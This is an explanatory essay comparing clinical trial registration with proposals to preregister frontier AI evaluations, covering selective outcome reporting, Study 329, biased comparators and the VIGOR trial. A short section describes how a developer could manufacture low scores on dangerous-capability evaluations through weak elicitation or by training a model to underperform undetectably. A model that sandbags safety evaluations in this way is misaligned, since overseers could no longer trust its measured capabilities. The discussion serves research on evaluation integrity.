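# Clinical trial registration as a model for preregistering frontier AI evaluations

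## Clinical trials, AI evaluations and the argument from one to the other

Clinical trial registration means entering a medical study's basic design in a public, time-stamped registry before the study starts. Leading medical journals and several governments require it because drug companies and academic researchers had left some disappointing trials unpublished and changed what counted as success in others after the fact. AI developers now face similar suspicion because they test their own models and choose which results to publish. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI evaluators also write down their plans in advance, and it cites drug trials as a precedent. How good a precedent they are depends on how the two kinds of testing work.

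### A drug trial from plan to result

In an invented example, a company recruits 400 patients to test a new migraine drug. A computer randomly assigns 200 to a treatment group, which takes the drug, and 200 to a control group, which takes something else, called the comparator. The comparator here is a placebo, an identical-looking pill with no active ingredient, so neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. The company could instead have chosen an established migraine drug, which would be harder to beat.

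Random assignment prevents doctors from steering healthier patients toward the new drug. This is usually its most important advantage, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the commentary on the main guideline for reporting trials. Random assignment also lets a statistician calculate how large a difference luck alone could produce.

Before the first patient enrolls, the company names a primary outcome, the one measurement that will decide whether the trial counts as a success. Hopewell and colleagues want this outcome to include the exact variable, the form in which it will be analyzed, the method of summarizing each group and the time point. A proper primary outcome would be the change in migraine days per month since the start of the trial, averaged over each group, at week 12, rather than just "migraine". The company will also record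 secondary outcomes (say pain severity, days off work and nausea) and any side effects.

All this goes into the protocol, the document that lays out the trial's aims, participants, treatments and methods. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that a protocol should cover at a minimum, including a reason for the choice of comparator. The analysis plan sets out how statisticians will process, test and interpret the data, including how they will handle patients who drop out. It may be a section of the protocol or a separate document. The trial's steering committee should approve the protocol before any patient is assigned to a group, but it has until the dataset closes for analysis to approve the full analysis plan. Investigators may change either for good reasons, such as slow recruitment. A departure from the registered plan is called a deviation, and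 it can be disclosed or silent.

Suppose that after 12 weeks the treatment group has 4.1 fewer migraine days a month and the placebo group has 3.2 fewer. People join migraine trials when their migraines are bad, so many improve anyway. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 4 days, a drug with no effect would produce a difference of at least 0.9 days, in either direction, in about 2.4% of such trials. By convention, a figure below 5% makes the result statistically significant. A statistically significant effect can still be small, and some patients might not think 0.9 fewer migraine days a month is worth the side effects.

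The conventional 5% false positive rate applies to a single test. If the company tested four unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. Real outcomes overlap, so the real chance would be somewhat lower, but the company could still present a lucky result as what the trial had been about. Choosing which measured outcomes to publish, or to call primary, according to their results is called selective outcome reporting. Looking at the data repeatedly also raises the false positive rate. Hopewell and colleagues calculate that five interim looks, each at the 5% level, raise it to nearly 19%.

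### How a developer tests a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numerical weights and saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Training may continue after a test, so the developer may sell a different checkpoint from the one it tested. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, points out that a company that alters a drug, by contrast, has to run new studies.

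The most familiar kind of test is a benchmark, a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy noted in a 2025 call for research proposals on AI evaluation that models at first scored under 2% on FrontierMath, and that OpenAI then reported 25% for its model o3. (Later models have scored far higher.) OpenAI ran the test itself, had access to the benchmark, and let o3 use significantly more computing power while answering. The increase was therefore due partly to the model and partly to the test conditions.

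A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping with a cyberattack. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes an ideal evaluation for chemical and biological weapons, which is structured like a drug trial. Novices with a moderate budget would try to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some with only textbooks and search engines, and the experimenters would compare their success rates. Nobody will run this experiment because it is too dangerous. Researchers can instead run an uplift study, which measures how much access to the model improves people's performance on a harmless substitute task, but this is also slow and expensive. Most evaluations in 2024 were therefore much simpler, such as sets of biology questions, and deliberately easier than the real task.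 A model that fails the easier test is presumably far from being able to do the real task, but passing is only weak evidence that it can.

A model's failure on a test is good evidence that it lacks a capability only if the testers got the best out of it. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, added training and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A model that looks harmless under one set of prompts may do much better under another. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* supposes that a fraction p of comparable teams could draw out a dangerous capability. The probability that n independent teams would all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that fewer than one team in a thousand could succeed, a developer would need about 3,000 failed attempts. At $1 million per attempt, that would cost $3 billion. According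 to the essay, three to ten experts carry out actual assessments.

Developers attach consequences to these tests by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry as meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. The 2021 tools are the baseline, so choosing a different year would change the threshold.

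Thresholds come with if-then commitments, the subject of the Carnegie Endowment paper. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy originally committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies followed. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development, but only seven stated an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. These policies also change. Anthropic (2026) released a third version of its own in February, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has a chapter on risk reports and outside review of them.

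The public mostly learns about this from the model report, which a developer publishes to describe a model's tests and risks. Many developers call it a system card or model card.

### Who runs the tests, and what they hope to find

In both industries, the seller does or pays for much of the testing. Hopewell and colleagues report that industry funded two thirds of the most highly cited trials published from 2019 to 2022. In a survey of 200 fully industry-funded trials, the funders helped design 87% and helped analyze the data in 73%. Industry-funded studies reach favorable conclusions about 1.34 times as often as others, though either biased testing or a tendency to fund trials of promising drugs could produce that ratio.

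Still, ethics committees, safety boards, contractors and regulators each handle part of a drug company's trial. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* marks most of the AI counterparts, including public registries, as "not a standard". Open Philanthropy mentions, however, that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. METR has also published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. But the developer still makes most of the decisions, and it also earns the revenue from the model.

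The result a developer hopes for depends on the test. A drug sponsor wants a positive result, because a drug that beats its comparator can go on sale, and an AI developer likewise wants a high score on a commercial benchmark. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer may prefer a low score, since a high one may oblige it to build expensive safeguards or postpone a launch. This pressure is partly deliberate. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea of such policies with METR, describes one original goal as a "forcing function", meaning that a company that has called a capability unsafe without certain safeguards will hurry to build them. The company will also have a reason to conclude that its model does not yet have the capability.

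A developer can manufacture a low score more easily than a high one. It doesn't have to search through outcomes for a lucky result. It can use weaker prompts or fewer tools and truthfully report that the model failed. A developer could also train the model to do worse, and Open Philanthropy raises the research question of how easily someone could do this on a dangerous-capability evaluation in a way that is hard to detect.

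It is less clear how strong this incentive is in practice. Customers pay for skill at finding software flaws, so a high score on a cybersecurity test has commercial value as well as drawbacks for the developer. Developers also sometimes publish unwelcome results. METR notes that OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" for biological risk. However, as Carnegie Endowment describes OpenAI's published framework at the time, the company could release a model rated "medium" after safeguards, but not one rated "high". Disclosing the "medium" ratings therefore had little consequence for OpenAI, and a result at the threshold for "high" would be a better test of the incentive.

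Medicine also has a reversed incentive when it comes to side effects, because a sponsor would like to find few of them, and a small or short trial makes them less likely to turn up. Hopewell and colleagues say that randomized trials usually lack the statistical power and follow-up to estimate harms adequately. They cite a review of 184 drug trials in leading journals, which found that 28% of the trials gave no details of how investigators had collected data on harms. The closest medical equivalent of a dangerous-capability evaluation is probably this search for side effects, rather than the test of whether the drug works.

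### Registration, preregistration and registered reports

People often use these terms interchangeably, but they bind a researcher to different degrees.

Registration means entering a study's basic design in a time-stamped registry before the study starts. For the migraine trial, the entry would give the drug, the comparator, the primary outcome and the planned number of patients. It need not include the full analysis plan, so the company could register the trial properly and still decide later how the analysis would handle patients who dropped out. Hopewell and colleagues warn that a registry record often leaves "large ambiguity" about important parts of the protocol and the statistics.

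Preregistration, which psychologists in particular have taken up, goes further. Researchers record their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan with a time stamp before the data exist. Readers can then compare the published analysis with the planned one. Nobody has to approve the plan, though, and a journal can still reject the paper because the result is uninteresting.

A registered report deals with that last problem. Reviewers examine the plan first, and the journal accepts the study before anyone knows the results, so publication does not depend on whether the findings are exciting. After the data are in, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan.

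Carro and colleagues write that most jurisdictions require drug trials' methods and analysis plans to be registered and approved in advance. A registry entry ordinarily contains less than that. The difference matters for any argument from medicine, because the evidence on how well trial registration has worked mostly concerns these less detailed entries, while the proposals for AI tend to ask for fuller plans.

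### The argument in four premises

The case for carrying the practice over to AI needs four claims, and each could be false while the others hold.

1. **Selective reporting did serious harm in medicine.** This says more than that researchers sometimes switched outcomes. The switching has to have been common, and to have misled doctors or regulators about which treatments work and which are safe.
2. **Registration reduced it.** This is a causal claim. Registered trials might look cleaner only because careful researchers are the ones who register.
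3. **AI evaluation has the same weakness.** Developers would have to be able to choose among benchmarks, comparators and methods of analysis once they have seen the scores, and outsiders would have to be unable to tell. Carro and colleagues hold that recent system cards from some of the largest developers give very little information about why they include the tests they do, or whether there were others.
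4. **The remedy works under AI's conditions.** A developer may test many checkpoints of one model, keep some test questions secret for safety, and prefer a low score to a high one. A plan written in advance would have to constrain it all the same.

Carro and colleagues state the first three almost in this order: buried evidence in medicine, a rule that helped, and similar incentives among AI developers. They spend less time defending the fourth, although they make a concession to it in their protocol, which lets evaluators revise an earlier stage as long as they document the change. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* raises a different kind of difficulty. Drug trials look for harm to the people who take the drug, and drug companies never had to develop a method for finding out whether a customer could use the product to attack somebody else.

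## Selective outcome reporting in drug trials

A company that dislikes a trial's result can hide it in several ways, some of which are much easier for outsiders to detect than others. *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting* (Chan, 2008) traces biased reporting to two decisions that researchers make based on the data: whether to publish the trial, and which analyses and results to include in the article.

### Five ways to hide a disappointing result

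If the drug in the invented migraine trial failed on its primary outcome, migraine days at week 12, the company could leave the trial unpublished. Doctors would then read only about the company's successful trials, a distortion that researchers call publication bias.

If the company does publish, it can omit an outcome, for example by recording days off work, finding no improvement and never mentioning them. It can swap the primary outcome, presenting pain severity as primary because pain severity improved and migraine days did not. It can keep the outcome but change the time point, reporting migraine days at week 8 because the drug happened to be ahead then. It can also redefine the outcome, for example by counting the patients whose migraine days halved instead of averaging everyone's reduction. Ghersi, Clarke and Simes, in *Selective reporting of the primary outcomes of clinical trials*,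 count a change in an outcome's definition separately from a switch to a different outcome, which is useful because an article can name the planned outcome and still report something else.

The fifth method, p-hacking, means trying analyses until one is significant. The outcome and time point may both match the plan, but the company tries adjusting for age or not, or removes a few patients with extreme results, and reports whichever version gives a p-value below 0.05. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* gives the example of a plan that called for an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to. The trial's published article instead reports a per-protocol analysis, which counts only patients who followed the treatment properly.

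All five happen after there are results. A sponsor can also bias a trial before then, for instance by choosing a weak comparator, but that is a different problem.

### How many chances a trial gives to luck

The earlier calculation used four outcomes. For k unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 23% for 5 outcomes, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) found a median of 20 efficacy outcomes per trial, meaning outcomes that measure whether the treatment works.

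The more closely outcomes are correlated, the lower the risk. People with fewer migraine days also tend to take fewer days off work, so if chance puts more of the patients who would have done better anyway in the treatment group, both outcomes improve. Perfectly correlated outcomes would amount to a single test, and the risk would stay at 5% however many there were. The table gives the chance of at least one false positive for partly correlated outcomes, assuming normally distributed test statistics and the same correlation between every pair.

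| Outcomes tested | Unrelated | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 18% | 13% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% | 17% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% | 22% |

Correlation between outcomes considerably lowers the risk of a false positive, but a trial of a useless drug that measures 20 closely related outcomes still has more than a one-in-five chance of a significant result. Correlation also makes false positives cluster, so three or four favorable outcomes may look like independent confirmations when they all reflect the same chance variation.

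Half of these false positives would favor the placebo, which doesn't help the company. The chance of at least one false positive in the drug's favor among 20 unrelated outcomes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. But changed time points and alternative analyses increase the number of tests. Four outcomes at two time points, each analyzed in three ways, make 24 tests, although these are highly correlated.

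Statisticians can correct for multiple tests, most simply by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result would need a p-value of 0.25% or less to count as significant. But the correction requires knowing how many tests the company ran, and a reader who sees four outcomes in an article can't tell whether the company tested only those four or many more.

### What the journals left out

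Chan and colleagues studied how often articles depart from trial plans, using the files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in Denmark. They found protocols for 274 randomized trials from 1994 and 1995, but only 102 of the trials had led to an article by 2003. For those 102, they compared the protocol and any amendments with every article, covering 3,736 outcomes.

A primary outcome appeared in the protocol or the articles of 82 trials. In 51 of these (62%), the researchers changed, omitted or introduced at least one primary outcome between protocol and publication. They demoted a primary outcome in 26 trials, left one out in 20, promoted a non-primary outcome to primary in 12, and introduced a primary outcome that the protocol did not mention in 11. Some trials had more than one of these changes. None of the articles disclosed the changes.

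The 62% measures inconsistency, though, and is weaker evidence of bias than it might seem. The changes favored statistically significant primary outcomes in 16 trials and nonsignificant ones in 14. In another 11 they went in both directions, and in 10 the direction was unclear. If researchers had swapped outcomes only to obtain significant results, the split should have been lopsided. Chan and colleagues suggest that bias could still explain the 14. A dropped significant result may have favored the control group, for example, or the researchers may have wanted to find no difference, as they often do with side effects. These explanations are plausible, but the 16 to 14 split can't establish them.

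Comparing outcomes within the same trial gives better evidence. Chan's team called an outcome fully reported if the articles gave enough data to include it in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of several trials. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant efficacy outcomes as for nonsignificant ones. A trial would have about this ratio if it fully reported 71% of its significant outcomes and 50% of the others. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* covers four studies of this question, all of which found the same tendency, with odds ratios from 2.2 to 4.7.

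The Danish figure for harms, 4.7, is a little surprising, because researchers trying to bury side effects would presumably give significant harms less space. But the analysis did not record which group a difference favored, so some of these results may have made the new treatment look safer than its comparator. Only 18 trials had enough variation to contribute to the figure. The size of the bias did not depend significantly on who had funded the trial, so selective reporting seems to be a habit of researchers in general as well as a commercial tactic.

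Later surveys have also found that inconsistency is common, but their estimates vary widely. In *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports*, Li, Abbade and colleagues (2018) reviewed 37 studies, whose figures for inconsistent outcomes ranged from 14% to 100%. The range is so wide that the studies almost certainly counted different things, and Li, Abbade and colleagues call for an agreed way of measuring inconsistency.

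### What doctors would have concluded

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured how far a doctor who relied on the journals would have been misled about one class of drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to register with it any trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug, and to state in advance exactly how they will collect and analyze the data. Its files therefore contain each trial's result under the original plan. Turner's team took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants from these files, with 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles.

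The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and companies or researchers published 37 of those. The other 36 were negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published as standalone articles, 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every article would have found positive results for 48 of 51 trials (94%), while the FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive.

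Missing trials and misreported ones contributed about equally to that gap. If all 51 articles had reported their results accurately, 37 of them (73%) would have been positive. Missing trials raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and misreporting raised it to 94%. In the 11 misreported trials, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the planned primary outcome. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave more prominence to a more favorable one.

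The drugs also looked stronger than they were. Turner and colleagues measured effect size as the difference between the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.31 in the FDA data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. Each of the 12 antidepressants still beat placebo when the researchers pooled all its trials, but doctors who weighed a drug's benefits against its side effects were using an inflated estimate of the benefits. The FDA had the full record, so in this case selective reporting misled doctors rather than the regulator.

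*Hiding negative trials by pooling them* later examined 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA and found 32 without a stand-alone article, but only nine of these were completely unpublished. The other 23 appeared in articles that combined several trials, and these articles gave the individual result on the original question for only 22% of the 23. Turner's team could not tell whether authors had failed to submit negative results or journals had refused them. According to *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, two studies of this question found that researchers had never submitted 97% to 99% of the unpublished work.

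Antidepressants are an unusually well-documented example, but *Reporting bias in medical research* found cases in 40 conditions, involving about 50 treatments.

### Study 329

The best-known case is a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression between 1994 and 1997. For eight weeks, 93 took paroxetine, 95 took the older antidepressant imipramine and 87 took a placebo.

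The protocol named two primary and six secondary outcomes. Both primary outcomes used the Hamilton scale (HAM-D), on which doctors score the severity of depression. They were the average change in score and the share of patients who responded, meaning that their score had fallen by at least half or was 8 or less. When researchers unblinded the data in October 1997, paroxetine was not significantly better than placebo on any of the eight outcomes.

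The 2001 article by Martin Keller and colleagues also listed eight outcomes, but not the same eight. *Clinical trials and drug promotion* (Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield, 2008) reconstructs the change from company documents revealed by a lawsuit. The p values in the table compare paroxetine with placebo, and the conventional threshold for statistical significance is 0.05.

| Outcome | Place in the protocol | In the 2001 article | p value |
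|---|---|---|---|
| Change in HAM-D score | Primary | Yes | 0.13 |
| Response (HAM-D halved, or 8 or less) | Primary | Yes | 0.11 |
| Depression scale of a psychiatric interview | Secondary | Yes | 0.07 |
| Average rating of overall improvement | Secondary | Yes | 0.09 |
| Checklist of independent functioning | Secondary | No | 0.15 |
| Self-perception profile | Secondary | No | 0.54 |
| Sickness impact scale | Secondary | No | 0.46 |
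| Relapse during continued treatment | Secondary | No | 0.24 |
| HAM-D of 8 or less ("remission") | None | Yes | 0.02 |
| HAM-D question on depressed mood | None | Yes | 0.001 |
| Interview question on depressed mood | None | Yes | 0.05 |
| Top two ratings of overall improvement | None | Yes | 0.02 |

Four successful outcomes had replaced four of the unsuccessful ones. The researchers had tested at least 19 outcomes beyond the original eight, so paroxetine succeeded on 4 of at least 27. At the 5% threshold, chance alone would produce an average of 1.35 significant results in 27 tests, and the four successes overlap heavily because all of them are ratings of mood or general improvement. The result in the table with a p value of 0.001 doesn't look like a fluke, since it would remain significant even if we divided the threshold by 27. But it comes from a single question on a 17-item scale, and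 the company had not set out to show an improvement on that question alone.

The article also blurred response, on which the drug had failed, with remission, on which it had succeeded. It said that paroxetine had beaten placebo on response, then gave the figures for remission. A careful reader could have found the true result in the main table, but the table did not disclose that four planned outcomes were missing. Peer reviewers noticed some of these problems. One reviewer at the first journal, which rejected the paper, pointed out that the two definitions overlapped. A reviewer at the second journal asked the authors to state their primary outcomes. They did, but did not say that the drug had failed on both.

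The company said the new outcomes came from an analysis plan written before the unblinding. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reports that GSK never provided this plan despite repeated requests. Jureidini and colleagues found that no document mentioned at least one of the outcomes, the interview question on depressed mood, until at least eight months after the unblinding. A senior company scientist testified that the analysis had shown "a strong statistical trend and we were looking for corroborative evidence".

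Le Noury and colleagues reanalyzed the trial according to its original protocol. Average depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point difference was less than the 4 points the protocol had set as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Neither paroxetine nor the trial's other drug beat placebo significantly on any planned outcome. The new efficacy calculations matched those in the company's internal report, so nobody had falsified the depression scores. The original paper had reached the opposite conclusion through its choice of outcomes and tests.

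The 2001 article reported suicidal or self-injurious behavior in 5 patients on paroxetine and 1 on placebo, mostly under the label "emotional lability". The reanalysis found 11 and 2, after including the weeks when patients were coming off the drugs and recoding events from the doctors' original descriptions. Some of those decisions were judgment calls, and Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that other choices would give other totals. Two of them had also worked for plaintiffs or their lawyers in cases involving GSK. But the company's internal report already listed 7 patients on paroxetine and 1 on placebo, so the article understated the problem even by the sponsor's count.

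The article had described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents". The FDA had not approved the drug for this age group, but doctors could still prescribe it. The company told its sales representatives in a memo that the trial showed "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety", and the article became one of the most cited in support of giving antidepressants to young people. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. GSK maintained that the article reflected its authors' honest views and was neither false nor misleading.

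### Innocent changes and biased ones

GSK's defense raises a general objection that researchers change their plans for many reasons and most may be acting in good faith. Chan and colleagues accept some of this, since a measurement can turn out to be impractical, or new evidence can discredit it halfway through a trial. Some protocols are also badly written. Of ten trials in which an outcome with no stated rank later became primary, four had protocols that named no primary outcome. Some researchers may also have thought "primary" meant whichever result turned out to be most interesting.

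Searching trial data for outcomes that confirm a belief carries the same risk of a false positive whether the researcher is sincere or cynical. According to Jureidini and colleagues, Keller's team said in 2003 that they believed paroxetine worked and that the Hamilton scale had been the wrong way to measure its effect. They may have been right about the scale, but they should have followed up the promising result on depressed mood by running a new trial with depressed mood as the primary outcome.

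Researchers therefore focus more on when a trial was changed than on why. Study 329 also included an innocent change. Recruitment was slow, and the company cut the target from 300 patients to 275 after finding that depression scores varied less than expected. It checked this without learning who was taking which drug, and it amended the protocol. The company could not have used this change to steer the result, because it did not yet know the result. By contrast, an outcome that first appears months after unblinding could have been chosen to fit the data.

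Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, argue that a discrepancy between a trial's registration and its published report can be legitimate, but that a trial's authors should report it so that readers can judge the potential for bias. They also note that discrepancies remained common after leading journals made registration a condition of publication. With the original data, other researchers can run the planned analysis to see whether the conclusion changes.

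The direction of changes across many trials is also informative, because innocent changes should sometimes turn a good result into a bad one. Among Turner's antidepressant trials, 11 that were not positive were published as positive, while none of the 37 published positive trials changed in the other direction. That pattern is very hard to explain by careless protocols or practical obstacles. The 16 to 14 split in the Danish trials is much easier to explain innocently.

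All of these checks need a document that predates the results. Chan's team got theirs from ethics committee files, Turner's from the FDA, and Jureidini's through a lawsuit. Asking the researchers is a poor substitute. When Chan and colleagues surveyed the people who had run the Danish trials, 42 of the 49 who replied said they had no unreported outcomes, but the protocols and articles showed that all 42 did.

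## Favorable comparators and other biases built into a trial's design

A company can make a good result more likely before it enrolls any patients, by choosing what the trial will compare, in whom, for how long and by what measure. It has little need to switch outcomes later, because the planned ones will probably come out well.

### Tilting a trial before it starts

In the invented migraine trial, the company tested its drug against a placebo. Beating a placebo shows that the drug has some effect, but a doctor who already prescribes an established migraine drug wants to know whether the new one is better. A company that suspects it isn't may avoid that comparison. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* covers 577 trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, by the 15 companies with the most entries there. About a third compared a product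 with a placebo, and another 18% compared doses or forms of the same product. Even in the 285 trials that compared different active treatments, 47% tested only products owned by a single company.

If the sponsor does test against a rival's drug, it can choose the dose. A dose that is too low makes the rival's drug look weak, and one that is too high causes extra side effects. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) describes both tactics in trials of newer antipsychotics, which doctors use for schizophrenia. Studies in the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without more benefit. Some trials by competitors still allowed up to 12 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although its most effective dose was 20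 mg. Raising the dose slowly can also put a drug at a disadvantage, because it delays the drug's effect and a short trial may end before patients have had much benefit.

Several trials gave patients an average of less than 400 mg of clozapine a day, which Heres and colleagues thought too low for people whom other drugs had failed. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies and found that clozapine at doses above 400 mg a day beat risperidone. The low doses in the earlier trials may therefore have changed which drug did better.

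Some trials, called noninferiority trials, aim to show only that a new drug is no worse than an old one. The company sets a margin, the largest shortfall it will accept, and the new drug passes if the 95% confidence interval for the shortfall stays within that margin. Heres and colleagues object to trials in which a drug could pass with just over 60% of the old drug's effect. Suppose an established migraine drug reduces migraine days by 4.1 a month, and a company tests an inert pill against it under a 60% rule. The pill may fall short by up to 1.64 days. Patients on placebo in the earlier example improved by 3.2 days, so the shortfall is only 0.9. With 300 patients per group and the same spread of results, the confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 1.5 days, and the company could announce that the inert pill was no worse than the established drug. A stricter margin would be a fraction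 of the 0.9 days by which the established drug beats placebo.

A short follow-up can miss harms that take time to appear. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication on drug safety, an FDA medical officer thought the early trials of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) might have shown no heart problems because most were short and used low doses.

A surrogate outcome is an easier measurement that stands in for the one patients care about. Rofecoxib was sold as gentler on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory painkillers. Between 15 and 30% of people who regularly take the older drugs have ulcers that doctors can see by endoscopy, but only 2 to 4% a year have bleeding or another problem they would notice. A trial that counts ulcers can be much smaller and faster than one that waits for bleeding, but a drug that reduces the number of ulcers might not prevent the serious ones.

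The sponsor also decides who can take part. Risperidone had been on sale for over five years when trials compared several newer antipsychotics with it, so some patients had already tried it without success. Enrolling these patients would bias a trial against risperidone. Heres and colleagues found that articles seldom stated whether the researchers had excluded them.

Any of these choices can be reasonable. Researchers may need a placebo group to find out whether a drug works at all, and using a surrogate outcome can bring a useful treatment to patients years earlier. It is therefore hard to prove from a single protocol that the sponsor was trying to bias the result.

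### How often the sponsor's drug wins

Heres and colleagues collected 42 reports of head-to-head antipsychotic trials, 33 of them company-funded. For 30 of the sponsored trials, they replaced the drug names in the abstract with "Drug A" and "Drug B", removed the doses, and asked two doctors who did not know the sponsor which drug came out ahead. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30.

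A tendency to fund trials of promising drugs can't explain such wins when two companies each test the same two drugs and each finds its own superior. Olanzapine, for example, can't be both better and worse than risperidone for the same patients at the same doses. Heres and colleagues grouped 21 reports by the pair of drugs and the sponsor, and 18 favored the sponsor's drug.

The contradiction could still come from how the trials were written up rather than how they were designed. The doctors judged abstracts, and a drug counted as the winner even if it was "about equal" to the drug it was compared with and had only minor advantages. Heres and colleagues say that most of the flaws they identified were subtle and that they have no proof any of them changed a result. To find out, someone would have to repeat a trial without the suspected flaw. Some of the wins probably reflected real differences,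 since the later pooled analysis found olanzapine more effective than four other drugs, including risperidone.

Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015) looked beyond psychiatry in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*. They took a random half of the randomized trials published in 2011 and kept the 319 that compared active treatments in at least 100 people. They counted a result as favorable if the experimental treatment succeeded on at least one main outcome from the protocol.

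| Group of trials | Favorable results | Registered |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded | 83.3% | 86.3% |
| Funded only by nonprofit institutions | 58.6% | 73.6% |

Companies registered their trials more often than nonprofit funders did and still obtained more favorable results. After accounting for funding and the type of design, Flacco and colleagues found no significant association between registration and favorable results. These findings are weak evidence about how well registration works, because a registry entry doesn't prove that the sponsor registered the trial on time or followed the plan.

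Success varied greatly with the type of design. Of the 57 industry-funded trials that aimed to show noninferiority or equivalence, 55 succeeded. Two companies jointly paid for a comparison of their competing drugs in only three of the 182 industry-funded trials, so rivals rarely had a say in the design. Flacco and colleagues offer four possible reasons for the companies' success: more rigorous trials, better choices of which drugs to test, designs that secure a good result, and failure to publish unfavorable trials. They could not determine how much each contributed.

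The broadest evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (latest version 2017), a review of 75 papers by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. Industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices had favorable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). The review also compared the studies on standard signs of bias, including poor randomization, patients lost to follow-up and selective outcome reporting. Industry studies did no worse on any of these and were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was getting which treatment. The reviewers conclude that the standard checks cannot explain the excess of favorable results. Those checks don't cover whether the rival drug was given at a fair dose, so a trial designed to favor the sponsor's drug could pass all of them.

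### VIGOR

The drug company Merck sponsored the VIGOR trial to compare rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (2000), by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, reports that 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took one drug or the other for a median of nine months. The primary outcome was a clinical event rather than a surrogate: bleeding, perforation, obstruction or an ulcer with symptoms. The rate of these events was 2.1 per 100 patients per year with rofecoxib, compared with 4.5 with naproxen.

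However, heart attacks were more common with rofecoxib, affecting 0.4% of patients compared with 0.1% on naproxen. The article presented this as a lower risk with naproxen (relative risk 0.2). Inverting that ratio gives a risk between four and five times as high with rofecoxib.

Both versions fit the data because the trial had no placebo group. Let *r* be the risk of a heart attack on rofecoxib divided by the risk on no drug, and *n* the same ratio for naproxen. VIGOR could measure only *r*/*n*, which was 4.25 on the published count. Rofecoxib might have quadrupled the risk while naproxen had no effect on it (*r* = 4.25, *n* = 1), or naproxen might have prevented three quarters of heart attacks while rofecoxib had no effect (*r* = 1, *n* = 0.24). With a placebo group, the researchers could have estimated *r* and *n* separately.

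The benign reading had some biological basis. Naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood platelets less likely to clump together, and rofecoxib doesn't. Bombardier and colleagues had recognized that this might affect the rates of heart attacks and strokes, and independent committees assessed these events for a future pooled analysis. But the design didn't include a separate analysis of them in VIGOR itself.

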